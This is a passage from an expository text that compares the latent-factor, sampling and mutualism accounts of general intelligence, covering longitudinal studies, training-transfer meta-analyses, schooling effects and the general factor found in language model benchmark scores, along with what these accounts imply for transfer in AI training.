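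A 2024 follow-up by Zhao and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, more directly tested the ability to combine skills. They fine-tuned models on short texts that each displayed two or three named skills. The models got better at writing texts with four or five skills, and at combining skills that the fine-tuning had left out. Combining skills therefore seems to be something a model can practise in itself, and it may be one of the parts that many tasks share.

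The skill graph has random overlap, as Thomson's model does, but a text needs all its skills at once, which is closer to process overlap theory than to Thomson's adding up of dice. The skills improve together because the overall error falls, and the theory assumes that fall instead of explaining it, so scale is in effect the common cause. The theory therefore explains less about transfer than it might seem to, and it doesn't address what would happen to the other skills if a developer trained a model on just one of them.

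### What the account predicts for training

Sampling does answer that question if we assume that practice improves the parts a task uses. Transfer should then be proportional to the parts two tasks share. Suppose arithmetic practice improves each of the 49 parts behind the invented arithmetic test by a tenth of a standard deviation. Arithmetic then rises by 0.70 standard deviations. Vocabulary, which shares about 31 of those parts, rises by 0.39, shape puzzles by 0.29 and memory span by 0.25. Dividing each of these three gains by 0.70 gives that test's correlation with arithmetic.

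The latent-factor account can also produce the same four numbers. The gains on the untrained tests are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6 to 0.5, just like their loadings, so a defender of g could say that practice raised g by about half a standard deviation and also raised the specific part of arithmetic. Even a training experiment cannot separate the two theories when overlap is perfectly random, but their predictions differ when it is uneven. If arithmetic shared 30 parts with shape puzzles and none with memory span, the sampling account predicts that arithmetic practice would help the puzzles a good deal and memory span not at all, whatever their g loadings.

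In people, the simple prediction fails. Working memory training hardly improves reasoning, although the two abilities correlate strongly. Thomson's explanation for such results was that practice may teach people which parts to use for a task without changing the parts themselves. Miner illustrates this with a football team, which can improve by playing together and cutting out wasted effort without any player getting better, so the players take little of the improvement to their other teams.

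This is plausible, and it means that overlap limits transfer but does not guarantee it. On this account, mathematics training should help a language model with science to the extent that it improves parts that science also uses. The gains that Yang and colleagues found in science, logic and puzzles are compatible with this prediction, but testing it would require a measure of overlap that is independent of those gains.

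The sampling account needs a further assumption to explain interference, since improving a shared part should never make another skill worse. Miner describes a 1919 proposal by J. R. Thompson, a different psychologist from Thomson, that some elements help on one test and hurt on another. For instance, a habit of writing out long solutions might help a model with mathematics but spoil its answers to simple requests. That would fit the losses that Huan and colleagues found after fine-tuning on worked solutions. But as Miner notes, elements of this kind could account for any set of correlations. The idea is testable only if someone can identify the parts. Nobody could identify Thomson's bonds, but researchers can switch off pieces of a language model and see which skills get worse.

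## The mutualism account

In both the latent-factor and the sampling accounts, test scores correlate because of something the tests have in common. *A dynamical model of general intelligence*, by the psychologist Han van der Maas and five co-authors, proposed the mutualism account, in which scores correlate because abilities help each other develop in childhood.

Abilities help each other develop in some familiar ways. A child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies, which make memory more efficient. Language helps children think, and thinking helps them work out what new words mean. Doing well at something makes people want to do more of it, which makes them better at it.

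### Lakes and the growth equation

The mathematics comes from ecology, as does the introductory example. Suppose ecologists measure several small lakes on water quality and on the number and variety of plants and animals, and lakes that do well on one measure do well on all the others. Factor analysis would then yield a general factor for lakes. There may be no hidden property behind this factor comparable to the mental energy that Spearman looked for. If clear water lets plants grow and plants shelter small animals, a lake with one advantage will end up with several.

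The lake example is only an illustration. Real lakes also contain a lot of competition, which van der Maas and his co-authors admit in a footnote would spoil the pattern.

Biologists describe interacting species with Lotka–Volterra equations, which are best known for predators and prey. The mutualism model puts abilities in place of species and lets them mostly help each other:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

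| Symbol | Meaning | Differs between people? |
|---|---|---|
| xᵢ | current level of ability *i* | yes |
| dxᵢ/dt | how fast that level is changing | yes |
| aᵢ | growth rate of ability *i* | yes |
| Kᵢ | limit: the level at which ability *i* would stop growing without help | yes |
| Mᵢⱼ | coupling: how strongly the level of ability *j* speeds or slows the growth of ability *i* | no |
| Σⱼ | the sum over all the other abilities | |

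The first half of the equation describes an ability growing on its own. Growth starts slowly, speeds up as the ability builds on itself, and stops when xᵢ reaches Kᵢ. The second half adds the effect of the other abilities. An ability with a limit of 3 would stop growing at 3 on its own. But if 15 other abilities are also at 3 and every coupling is 0.05, they raise its stopping point by 0.05 × 15 × 3 = 2.25, so it keeps growing towards 5.25. The others grow for the same reason, which raises the stopping point again. If all 16 have a limit of 3, they settle at 12.

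Every quantity in the equation describes one ability or one pair of abilities, and none represents general intelligence. The model also assumes that a person's limits on different abilities are unrelated, so someone with a high limit for memory is no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for language.

### Where growth stops

An ability stops growing when dxᵢ/dt is zero. Setting the equation to zero and multiplying it by Kᵢ/(aᵢxᵢ) leaves

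0 = Kᵢ − xᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, or xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

So the final level of an ability is its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. For all abilities at once, let x be the list of levels, K the list of limits and M the table of couplings, with zeros on the diagonal because no ability is coupled to itself. Then

x = K + Mx

(I − M)x = K

x = (I − M)⁻¹K

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, and the exponent −1 is the matrix equivalent of division. When the couplings are weak enough for growth to stop, (I − M)⁻¹ equals I + M + M² + M³ + …. The I term represents each ability's own limit, M represents direct help between abilities, M² represents help that passes through one intermediate ability, and higher powers represent help through longer chains.

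In this model, a child's growth rates and starting levels have no effect on where the child ends up.

### How unrelated limits produce correlated abilities

Suppose there are 16 abilities and every coupling has the same value, c. Let S be the sum of a person's 16 final levels and T the sum of the 16 limits. Each ability gets help from all the others, whose levels add up to S − xᵢ:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + c(S − xᵢ)

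(1 + c)xᵢ = Kᵢ + cS

Adding up this line for all 16 abilities gives (1 + c)S = T + 16cS, so S = T/(1 − 15c). Putting that back in gives

(1 + c)xᵢ = Kᵢ + bT, where b = c/(1 − 15c)

Each ability therefore depends on its own limit and on the total of all the limits. To find the correlation between two abilities, give every limit a variance of 1. The limits are unrelated, so their total T has a variance of 16, and the covariance of any one limit with T is 1. Leaving out the factor 1 + c, which is the same for every ability, we get:

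covariance of two abilities = b + b + 16b² = 2b + 16b²

variance of one ability = 1 + 2b + 16b²

correlation = (2b + 16b²)/(1 + 2b + 16b²)

The last column of the table below assumes an average limit of 3.

| Coupling c | b | 2b + 16b² | Correlation | Average final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.03 | 0.055 | 0.157 | 0.14 | 5.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.200 | 1.040 | 0.51 | 12 |

Couplings of only 0.05 produce a correlation of 0.51, because there are so many of them and because each ability's effect on the others feeds back to it. For the same reasons, raising the coupling from 0.03 to 0.05 almost quadruples the correlation. At a coupling of 1/15, or about 0.067, the expression 1 − 15c reaches zero, and at that value or above the abilities would grow without limit.

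T is the sum of 16 unrelated limits, so it is not g under another name, even though it affects every ability. One person may have a high total because of memory, another because of language, and a third because none of their limits is low. Raising T means raising at least one particular limit, which affects some abilities more than others. With couplings of 0.05, raising one limit by 1 raises the corresponding ability by 1.14 and each of the others by 0.19. In this model, g is an index like the economic one, but the model also explains why the numbers in the index rise together.

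### The same correlations as a single cause

If every pair of abilities correlates at 0.51, a one-factor model with every loading equal to √0.51 (about 0.71) produces the same correlations, because the product of any two loadings is 0.51. The variances also match, so the two models imply the same covariance matrix.

*A dynamical model of general intelligence* demonstrates this with three simulations of 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. When the abilities had unrelated limits and no coupling, their correlations were close to zero. When there was no coupling but the limits correlated at 0.5, as they would if one cause affected them all, the abilities correlated at about 0.5 and one factor fitted the scores well. Unrelated limits with couplings of 0.05 produced almost the same result.

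The match depends on the couplings being equal. Suppose four abilities form a ring, and each helps only its two neighbours, with a coupling of 0.2. The steady-state formula gives a correlation of 0.43 between neighbours and 0.24 between opposite abilities, which affect each other only indirectly. Spearman's tetrad equation requires the product of the two correlations to be the same however the four abilities are paired. Pairing neighbours gives 0.43 × 0.43 = 0.18, but pairing opposites gives 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.06, so a single common cause could not produce these correlations.

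### Unequal and negative couplings

In the mutualism account, abilities need not help each other equally. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* explains that the couplings between abilities may be weak, many may be missing, and an ability may help another without getting help in return. Van der Maas and colleagues consider it important that the model works with few and weak couplings, because what people learn in one area often transfers weakly and only to related areas.

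Couplings can also be negative, because time spent becoming an expert at chess can't be spent becoming an expert at something else. In further simulations, the average coupling stayed at 0.05 while the individual couplings varied more and more, until about a fifth of them were negative. The average correlation hardly changed and the positive manifold remained, but the correlations varied more and took more factors to describe.

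Grouped couplings produce the hierarchy of abilities that psychologists find in real data. In one simulation, 16 abilities formed four groups, with couplings of 0.08 within a group and 0.02 between groups. The steady-state formula gives correlations of about 0.25 between abilities in the same group and about 0.13 between abilities in different groups. Fitting the simulated scores required four factors, which correlated with each other and so yielded a general factor above them. The model can therefore produce both g and the group factors below it without a common cause at either level.

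When couplings are unequal, a high g loading is hard to interpret, because an ability can load highly either by helping many others or by receiving help from many others. In simulations of these two cases, the sixteenth ability had the highest loading both times. Training an ability that strongly helps the others would improve them more than training one that mainly receives help, but loadings alone are not enough to distinguish the two kinds.

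Sixteen abilities have 240 possible couplings but only 120 correlations, so a researcher who can choose the couplings freely can fit almost any table of correlations. The model therefore makes testable predictions only if other evidence fixes some of the couplings. For example, if an experiment showed that better short-term memory improves arithmetic, that coupling would have to be positive.

### What the model explains about development

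Tests in the first three years of life hardly predict intelligence at 18, while tests in late childhood predict it fairly well, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.80. The mutualism model reproduces this pattern. In the model, early levels depend on starting points and growth rates, which have no effect on final levels. The limits start to matter only as the abilities approach them. The simulation with correlated limits and no coupling showed the same pattern, which follows from S-shaped growth, so the pattern doesn't favour mutualism over g.

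The model could also explain why intelligence becomes more heritable as children grow up, meaning that genetic differences account for more of the differences between people. If genes mainly affect the limits and have less effect on growth rates, their influence will show only late in development. Each limit can have its own genes, which fits the failure to find any single gene with a strong effect on intelligence. But the explanation depends mostly on the assumption that genes act mainly on the limits, which a defender of g could also make.

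Coupling alone doesn't explain why tests with higher g loadings also tend to be more heritable. The model reproduces this pattern only if the genetic influences on different limits correlate, at between 0.01 and 0.09. These correlations are tiny, but they bring back a little of the common cause that the theory was supposed to replace, and van der Maas and his co-authors concede that they undermine the idea of the model.

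### What the model assumes

The model assumes that most couplings are positive. The evidence for this is mainly plausible examples, such as memory and strategies, rather than measured values. The model also assumes that everyone has the same couplings, although van der Maas and colleagues think they probably differ between people. This assumption matters less, since simulations with randomly varying couplings still produced a positive manifold.

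The assumption of unrelated limits is more doubtful. Anything that affects the whole brain, such as poor nutrition, would presumably lower many limits together. The simulations show that a positive manifold can arise when limits are unrelated, but not that people's limits are unrelated.

The complaint that nobody has identified g also applies to mutualism, because nobody has yet independently measured its limits and couplings, or even settled which abilities belong in the equation. The later chapter *Psychological Network Models* repeats the complaint about g in a more general form.

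A single measurable quantity that correlated perfectly with g would count heavily against the mutualism account. So would a strong general factor in infancy, before the abilities have had time to strengthen each other. The psychologist Gilles Gignac has argued that g is already stable from the age of three.

Brain damage is a problem for mutualism as well as for sampling. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* replies that abilities can depend on each other while they develop but not afterwards, so damage to one need not harm the rest. The model's equation doesn't imply this as it stands. With 16 abilities, limits that average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and couplings of 0.05, losing one ability entirely would lower the average of the others from 12 to 10, a drop of almost three standard deviations. The reply works only if the couplings stop acting once development is over, for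 example because growth rates fall to zero.

### Intelligence as a network of facts

The growth equation does not specify what an ability consists of. *Evolving networks of human intelligence* (Savi, Marsman and van der Maas, 2021) describes a model, first published in 2019, that starts from single facts and procedures. Each person has a network of these, each either mastered or not, and two can connect only if both are mastered or both are unmastered.

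For example, a child who has memorised that 8 + 5 is 13 has mastered one fact that isn't connected to any others. Learning a procedure for such sums gives the child a whole group of connected facts, all mastered. If the child always forgets to carry the one, the sums that need carrying are still connected, but they come out wrong.

The positive manifold follows from the rule about connections. Suppose two facts belong to the same connected group in 20% of people. Those people have mastered both facts or neither. In the other 80%, if each fact has a 50% chance of being mastered, the two will match half the time by chance. Overall they match in 20% + 40% = 60% of people, which gives a correlation of 0.2. As long as any two facts could end up in the same group, every correlation is positive. If facts from the same subject are more likely to connect than facts from different subjects, the correlations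 also form a hierarchy.

This model combines features of sampling and mutualism. Its facts and procedures are small elements like Thomson's bonds, but tests with no elements in common would still correlate because the elements are connected, much as abilities are in the growth equation.

In 2017, van der Maas and colleagues combined the two theories more directly. In their model, abilities help each other grow, and each test draws on several abilities at once, which adds a second source of correlation. Some abilities, such as working memory, have stronger couplings than others. The model also includes feedback from the environment, as when a child who is good at basketball gets better coaching and improves further. The unified model is probably more realistic than any of the three theories alone, but harder to test, because the same correlation could come from several sources.

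The wiring model is less developed than its description as a growing network suggests. Savi and colleagues acknowledge that its equations describe a finished network. Adding and removing facts over time could break the guarantee of positive correlations, and the workarounds they propose all have limitations. *Mitochondrial Functioning ≠ General Intelligence*, written by the model's developers, calls it "rudimentary at present".

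### What the account predicts for training

Mutualism predicts much less transfer than the correlations between abilities would suggest. Take the 16 abilities with couplings of 0.05 again, and suppose that practice permanently raises one of them by one standard deviation. Each of the other 15 then rises by some amount y, because of the practised ability and because of the 14 others that have also risen:

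y = 0.05 × (1 + 14y), so y = 0.05/0.30 = 0.17

The abilities correlate at 0.51, but only 0.17 of a gain in one ability carries over to each of the others. The simplest version of the sampling account predicts that 0.51 of the gain would carry over.

This helps explain why working memory training fails to improve reasoning. If all 16 abilities were coupled equally, and strongly enough to produce the lower estimate of their correlation, 0.72, transfer would still be only 0.26. The gain of about 0.3 standard deviations on other working memory tasks should then raise reasoning by about 0.08, which fits the gain of under 0.1 in the training studies. Real couplings are surely not all equal, so the agreement is partly luck, but the account can accommodate a strong correlation with weak transfer.

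None of these works applies the growth equation to AI training, so what follows is an extrapolation. Children keep practising many abilities at once, so a gain in one can speed up growth in the others. A language model gets no practice in science while it trains only on mathematics. If the two abilities are coupled, better mathematics would make later science training more effective. To test this, a researcher could train one of two identical copies of a model on mathematics, then train both on the same science material and check whether the first copy learns faster, after accounting for any head start in science.

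Yang and colleagues found a different kind of gain, in which science scores rose without any science training. Shared parts explain this more naturally than coupling does. A defender of mutualism could count any effect of one skill on another as coupling, but then the theory would only restate the transfer it was meant to explain. Pretraining is a much better place to look for coupling, because the model practises many skills together for a long time.

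Mutualism also allows coupling to be stronger in one direction than the other, so it can accommodate a case where mathematics training helps science much more than science training helps mathematics. In the simplest version of the sampling account, by contrast, transfer measured in standard deviations is the same in both directions.

The mutualism account accommodates interference more easily than the other two, because a coupling can be negative. The losses that Huan and colleagues found after fine-tuning would be an example if what the model newly learned had suppressed its old skills. But the equation doesn't determine which couplings are negative. Researchers would have to measure them in one set of training runs and then use them to predict the losses in another.

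## Tests of the three accounts in people

Adult test scores can't separate the three accounts, but evidence about growth, training and age might, because the accounts make different predictions about each.

| Question | Latent-factor account | Sampling account | Mutualism account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the level of ability A predict later growth in B? | Not once g is accounted for | Only with extra assumptions about how the parts grow | Yes, usually positively |
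| Does training A improve B? | Only if it raises g, and then every ability improves in proportion to its loading | Yes, as far as it improves parts that both use | Yes, but often weakly, and mainly while B is still developing |
| Do correlations rise with age? | No | No, if tests draw on the same parts at every age | Yes, during childhood |

### The latent change score model

To test the first prediction, researchers measure two abilities in the same people at least twice. The latent change score model then splits each later score into the earlier score and a change:

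reasoning at time 2 = reasoning at time 1 + change in reasoning

The change is "latent" because the model treats it as an unobserved variable, so researchers can estimate how much it varies between people and what predicts it. With one test per ability, it is simply the difference between the two scores. A second equation explains it:

change in reasoning = constant + β × reasoning at time 1 + γ × vocabulary at time 1 + remainder

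β (beta) is called self-feedback and is usually negative. People with high scores tend to gain less, partly because they are nearer their limit and partly because some of them were lucky the first time. γ (gamma) is the coupling, the counterpart of Mᵢⱼ in the mutualism equation. If γ is 0.05 and two students start with the same reasoning score, but one scores 10 points higher in vocabulary, that student should gain half a point more in reasoning.

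A matching pair of equations describes vocabulary. Researchers fit all four equations together and let the two remainders correlate, which allows for other influences on both abilities.

Mutualism requires a positive coupling between reasoning and vocabulary in both directions. The psychologist Raymond Cattell's investment theory holds that people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge, so it has a coupling from reasoning to vocabulary but none from vocabulary to reasoning. The g version of the model has no couplings, and a single g causes both scores on each occasion.

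### Vocabulary and reasoning

*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) compared the three accounts in 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 were tested again about a year and a half later. They took a vocabulary test, which asked for the meanings of words, and a reasoning test, which asked them to complete visual patterns. Higher starting scores on each test predicted larger gains on the other. Among people who started with equal reasoning scores, those whose vocabulary was one standard deviation higher gained 0.20 standard deviations more in reasoning, or roughly 0.4 points on a test where scores ranged from 14 to 35.

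The mutualism version fitted much better than the other two, with a misfit of 0.1 (lower is better), compared with 26.3 for investment theory and 30.1 for g. It had only one more parameter than either. But there was little growth to explain at this age, because average scores rose only from 29.0 to 29.6 in reasoning and from 58.6 to 59.0 in vocabulary. Kievit and colleagues predicted that couplings would be stronger in younger children, who develop faster.

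Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, tested this prediction in 227 children at the ages of six, seven and eight. Griffiths, Kievit and Norbury (2022), in *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children*, followed 501 older children and deliberately included many with weak language skills. The reasoning test had these children copy patterns with coloured blocks, and their average score rose from 20 to 36 over about the first three years.

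| Study | People tested in each round | Time between rounds | Vocabulary to reasoning | Reasoning to vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kievit and colleagues, ages 14–25 | 785, 566 | 1.5 years | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Kievit and colleagues, ages 6–8 | 227 at the start | 1 year, 1 year | 0.33, 0.45 | 0.22, 0.28 |
| Griffiths and colleagues, ages 7–13 | 501, 384, 196 | 39 months, 19 months | 0.22, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.29 |

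The couplings were indeed larger in the youngest children, but the difference from the adolescents was statistically clear only for the coupling from vocabulary to reasoning. In all three studies, the estimates from vocabulary to reasoning were larger than those from reasoning to vocabulary, which fits poorly with investment theory. The estimates for the older children are imprecise. For example, the 0.33 could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.61, partly because the Covid pandemic closed schools during the third round.

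Other pairs of abilities give less consistent results. Kievit and colleagues cite a study in which vocabulary predicted gains in reading comprehension, but reading comprehension did not predict gains in vocabulary. Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, tested 341 German students twice, a year apart, and published their analysis plan in advance. Students who reasoned better did not gain significantly more knowledge, but reasoning and the enjoyment of thinking did predict growth in each other. These results don't refute mutualism because it allows any particular coupling to be absent, which also makes it hard to refute with studies of single pairs.

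### How a common cause could mimic coupling

Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues (2023), in *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate*, argue that the couplings in adolescents may be an artefact of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose two students both score 28 in reasoning, but the first has an excellent vocabulary and the second a poor one. Because the two abilities correlate, the first student probably scored below their true reasoning ability and the second above it. At the next test the first student's score will tend to rise and the second's to fall, even if vocabulary has no effect on reasoning.

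When Sorjonen and colleagues reanalysed the data without adjusting for people's starting level in reasoning, the coupling from vocabulary to reasoning disappeared. Vocabulary and reasoning correlated at 0.374 at the start, and self-feedback in reasoning was −0.602, so the overall relation between vocabulary and gains in reasoning was

0.203 + 0.374 × (−0.602) = −0.022

People with better vocabularies therefore gained more in reasoning than people who started with the same reasoning score, but no more than others overall.

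Regression to the mean could account for a good part of the published figure. The reasoning test has a reliability of 0.90, so about a tenth of the variance in scores is noise. Even if nobody's real ability changed, this noise would produce a coupling of about 0.10, half of what Kievit and colleagues found. Day-to-day variation in performance would add to this, because the reliability figure comes from comparing two halves of the same test and so doesn't capture that variation.

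But leaving out the starting level could hide a real benefit from vocabulary. In the mutualism equation, growth slows as an ability approaches its limit, and people with good vocabularies also tend to reason well, so they may have less room to improve their reasoning. The study of six- to eight-year-olds is also harder to dismiss, because it still found sizeable couplings after correcting for the known unreliability of both tests. However, the simulations by Sorjonen and colleagues produced false couplings even when several measures of the outcome reduced the noise, as long as people's scores fluctuated around a stable personal level.

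A simple g probably doesn't explain the couplings in young children. Kievit and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets of 227 children each, in which g was the only link between the two abilities, and their method correctly selected the g model in 999. More complicated common causes remain possible. For example, a home full of books might give a child a large vocabulary at six and better reasoning at eight, without the vocabulary improving the reasoning. After accounting for coupling, the remaining changes in the two abilities still correlated at 0.10 in the adolescents and 0.30 in the children, which suggests that something else was affecting both.

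Overlap between the tests could also contribute. Kievit and colleagues suggest that people may solve visual puzzles partly with verbal strategies, such as putting a rule into words. If so, the vocabulary and reasoning tests draw on some of the same parts, as the sampling account holds. None of these studies included a sampling model in its comparison.

The same dispute has arisen over a newer study. Ren and colleagues (2026) reported that reasoning and the ability to learn associations reinforced each other in 160 Chinese schoolchildren. In *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models to them. All five fitted very well, including one with only common causes and no coupling. A sample this small can't distinguish between the theories.

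The growth studies favour mutualism over investment theory and over a single g, but they don't show that one ability causes another to grow. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Abilities Seem to Reinforce Each Other in Adolescence* reports that the first study's researchers accept this limit.

### Gignac's two objections

If mutualism is right, the general factor should be weak in toddlers and strengthen through childhood. Gignac (2014) tested this in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, using data from 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The study measured omega hierarchical, the share of the variance in people's total scores that comes from the general factor. It rose slightly from age 2.5 to about 10, but Gignac attributes much or all of the rise to differences in how many tests each age group took.

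Omega hierarchical depends on the number of tests because specific skills partly cancel out in a total score. If six tests each have a loading of 0.7 on g and share nothing else, omega hierarchical is 0.85. With twelve such tests it is 0.92, although each test depends on g as much as before.

Gignac's result favours the latent-factor account, and it is also consistent with sampling if tests overlap equally at every age. It is a serious problem for the version of mutualism in which abilities start out unrelated, because vocabulary and reasoning grow mostly after the age of two and a half. Kievit and colleagues think it more likely that children differ consistently from very early on and that the abilities then strengthen each other, which enlarges the differences. This version fits the data better but drops the theory's most striking claim, that the positive manifold needs no common cause.

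Evidence from old age also points towards a common cause. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* reports that as people age, changes in different abilities share about two thirds of their variance, so someone whose memory declines quickly tends to decline quickly in other abilities too. The simplest explanation would be general deterioration of the brain. Kievit and colleagues suggest that abilities might also depend on one another to stay at their adult level, in which case a loss in one would lower the others.

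Gignac's second objection, as van der Maas and colleagues describe it, is that mutual help between groups of abilities, such as verbal and spatial ones, should leave positive correlations between the groups beyond those that g explains. He found none in several data sets. He thought it very unlikely that mutual help would happen to produce correlations that a single factor could explain so well.

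Van der Maas and Kan (2016), in *Comment on "Residual group-level factor associations"*, showed with simulations that the main premise of this argument is wrong. For example, equal couplings fit a one-factor model exactly, with no residual associations. Couplings between individual abilities can even be uneven, provided the differences average out across groups of abilities. Gignac's finding therefore counts against couplings that are much stronger between some groups than others, but not against mutualism in general.

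### Near and far transfer from training

Training experiments avoid the problem of common causes because the researcher decides who practises what. Psychologists distinguish near transfer (between closely related skills, such as algebra and geometry) from far transfer (between loosely related skills, such as algebra and Chinese).

Other kinds of cognitive training, like working memory training, fail to produce far transfer. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) summarises an analysis that pooled 14 earlier meta-analyses, with 332 samples and 21,968 participants. The average far-transfer gain was 0.12 standard deviations across all studies. It fell to zero when the analysis corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and included only studies whose control groups did some other activity.

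| Training | Participants | Far transfer, all studies | Far transfer, stricter analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Working memory | Adults | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Action video games | Adults | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Music | Children | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess | Children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Games with physical exercise | Older adults | 0.15 | −0.02 |

The differences between programmes were no larger than chance would produce, so there is no sign that any programme works better than the others. The chess result is weak on its own because only three samples met the stricter standard.

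Near transfer occurs, and its size depends on the participants' age. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults*, which pooled six meta-analyses, also found a small gain in working memory. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* attributes transfer to components that two tasks share, as the sampling account does.

Near transfer without far transfer fits that account if related tasks share many trainable parts and unrelated tasks share few. It doesn't fit the simplest version, in which practicing one task should improve performance on any other task strongly correlated with it. Like the earlier working memory results, it also fits the view that practice doesn't change g.

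### Does schooling raise g?

School lasts for years and covers many subjects, so it might succeed where a few weeks of training fail. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants, from studies designed to separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of clever children to stay in school longer.

*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* lists estimates by stage of education. Starting school a year earlier raised IQ by 5.2 points, an extra year of basic schooling by 2.1, and an extra year of higher education by 1.2. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points, so these gains are about 0.35, 0.14 and 0.08 standard deviations.

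The first two estimates are the most trustworthy because they come from natural experiments. Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school differ by a year of schooling but hardly at all in age. Changes in the law allow a similar comparison. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different areas, and a study of more than 100,000 men estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points per year of extra schooling.

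The estimate for higher education comes from comparing people with similar earlier test scores. *A formal model* argues that this exaggerates the effect, because those scores contain error. Among people with the same early score, those who go on to university were probably more able than their score suggested. Sorjonen and colleagues found the same problem in the growth studies.

IQ can rise without a rise in g, because it combines scores on many tests and goes up even if people improve at only some of them. Spearman believed that education mainly affected specific abilities.

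Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tested whether schooling affects g, performance on specific tests, or both. They studied 1,091 people in Scotland, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at age 11. All of them joined a follow-up at about age 70 that included ten tests. The researchers compared three models, each of which took account of the score at 11. Years of schooling affected only g in the first model, g and two specific tests in the second, and only specific tests in the third.

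The third model fitted best. Schooling had direct links to seven of the ten tests, with standardised weights from 0.06 to 0.15. The largest was for remembering stories. Schooling had no significant link to the three tests of holding and rearranging numbers, letters or positions in memory. If schooling had raised g, those three scores should have risen too, in proportion to their loadings on g.

This is good but not conclusive evidence against a broad effect. All three models fitted well and almost equally by conventional measures, and only a more sensitive comparison favoured the third. The participants also took the ten tests more than 50 years after leaving school, so an early rise in g could have faded by then.

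Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found that the gains from schooling last throughout life and appear in every broad category of ability they examined. Such broad gains can come from improving many abilities separately, because schools teach many things. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* argues that the schooling evidence counts against an effect on a causal g and fits mutualism. The evidence fits sampling just as well. *School changes minds* found that schooling modestly improves children's executive functions, such as sustained attention, and according to process overlap theory, nearly all tests draw on these functions.

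### Whether weak transfer counts against mutualism

Van der Maas and colleagues expect weak couplings to produce weak transfer. In the model with 16 abilities and couplings of 0.05, raising working memory by 0.3 standard deviations should improve reasoning by only 0.05.

Even 0.05 looks slightly too high, because the sampling error that Gobet and Sala report implies a margin of about 0.03 on either side of their average of zero. But this assumes that their correction for publication bias is accurate, and such corrections are rough. The pooled trials are therefore evidence against mutualism but don't refute it.

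The schooling study is less of a problem for the model. If schooling improves a specific ability by 0.15, the model predicts a gain of about 0.03 in each of the other abilities, which is too small to detect reliably in 1,091 people.

A defender could also say that most couplings are missing. In that case, the few kinds of training that improve a strongly coupled ability should transfer unusually well. Gobet and Sala found no such exception among training in working memory, video games, music, chess and exercise games. Researchers may have trained the wrong abilities, since the growth studies suggest vocabulary would be a better choice.

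Mutualism describes growth over years, whereas a shared component could help with other tasks as soon as someone has practised it. Tests taken just after a short training programme would therefore miss most of the benefit that mutualism predicts, particularly in adults, whose abilities have largely stopped growing.

A fairer test would improve young children's vocabulary and then track their reasoning. If the coupling of 0.33 between the ages of six and seven is causal, a programme that raises vocabulary by 0.3 standard deviations should increase the next year's gain in reasoning by about 0.1 standard deviations of those gains. A trial with 1,600 children in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Griffiths and colleagues call for this kind of experiment in children with language disorders, whose couplings appeared as strong as those of other children.

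## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Analyses with more models have mostly found one dominant factor.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share their models. Many were near-copies of each other, so they reduced the sample to 591. Scores on the 12 tests were all positively correlated with each other. The average correlation was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. In people, the average correlation is usually 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance.

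The higher reliability of AI benchmarks explains only a little of this difference. Some benchmarks have thousands of questions, so luck hardly affects their scores. The benchmarks' median reliability was 0.97, compared with an average of 0.88 for the parts of a standard human intelligence test. If the benchmarks' reliability were also 0.88, the correlation of 0.73 would still be about 0.66.

The narrow choice of tests probably matters more. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, and none of the 12 tested spatial ability or memory. Even so, the verbal tests in the standard human battery also resemble each other, and they correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

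The factor was at least as strong in a later, smaller sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. A model's rank in coding therefore predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

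### Achievement or intelligence

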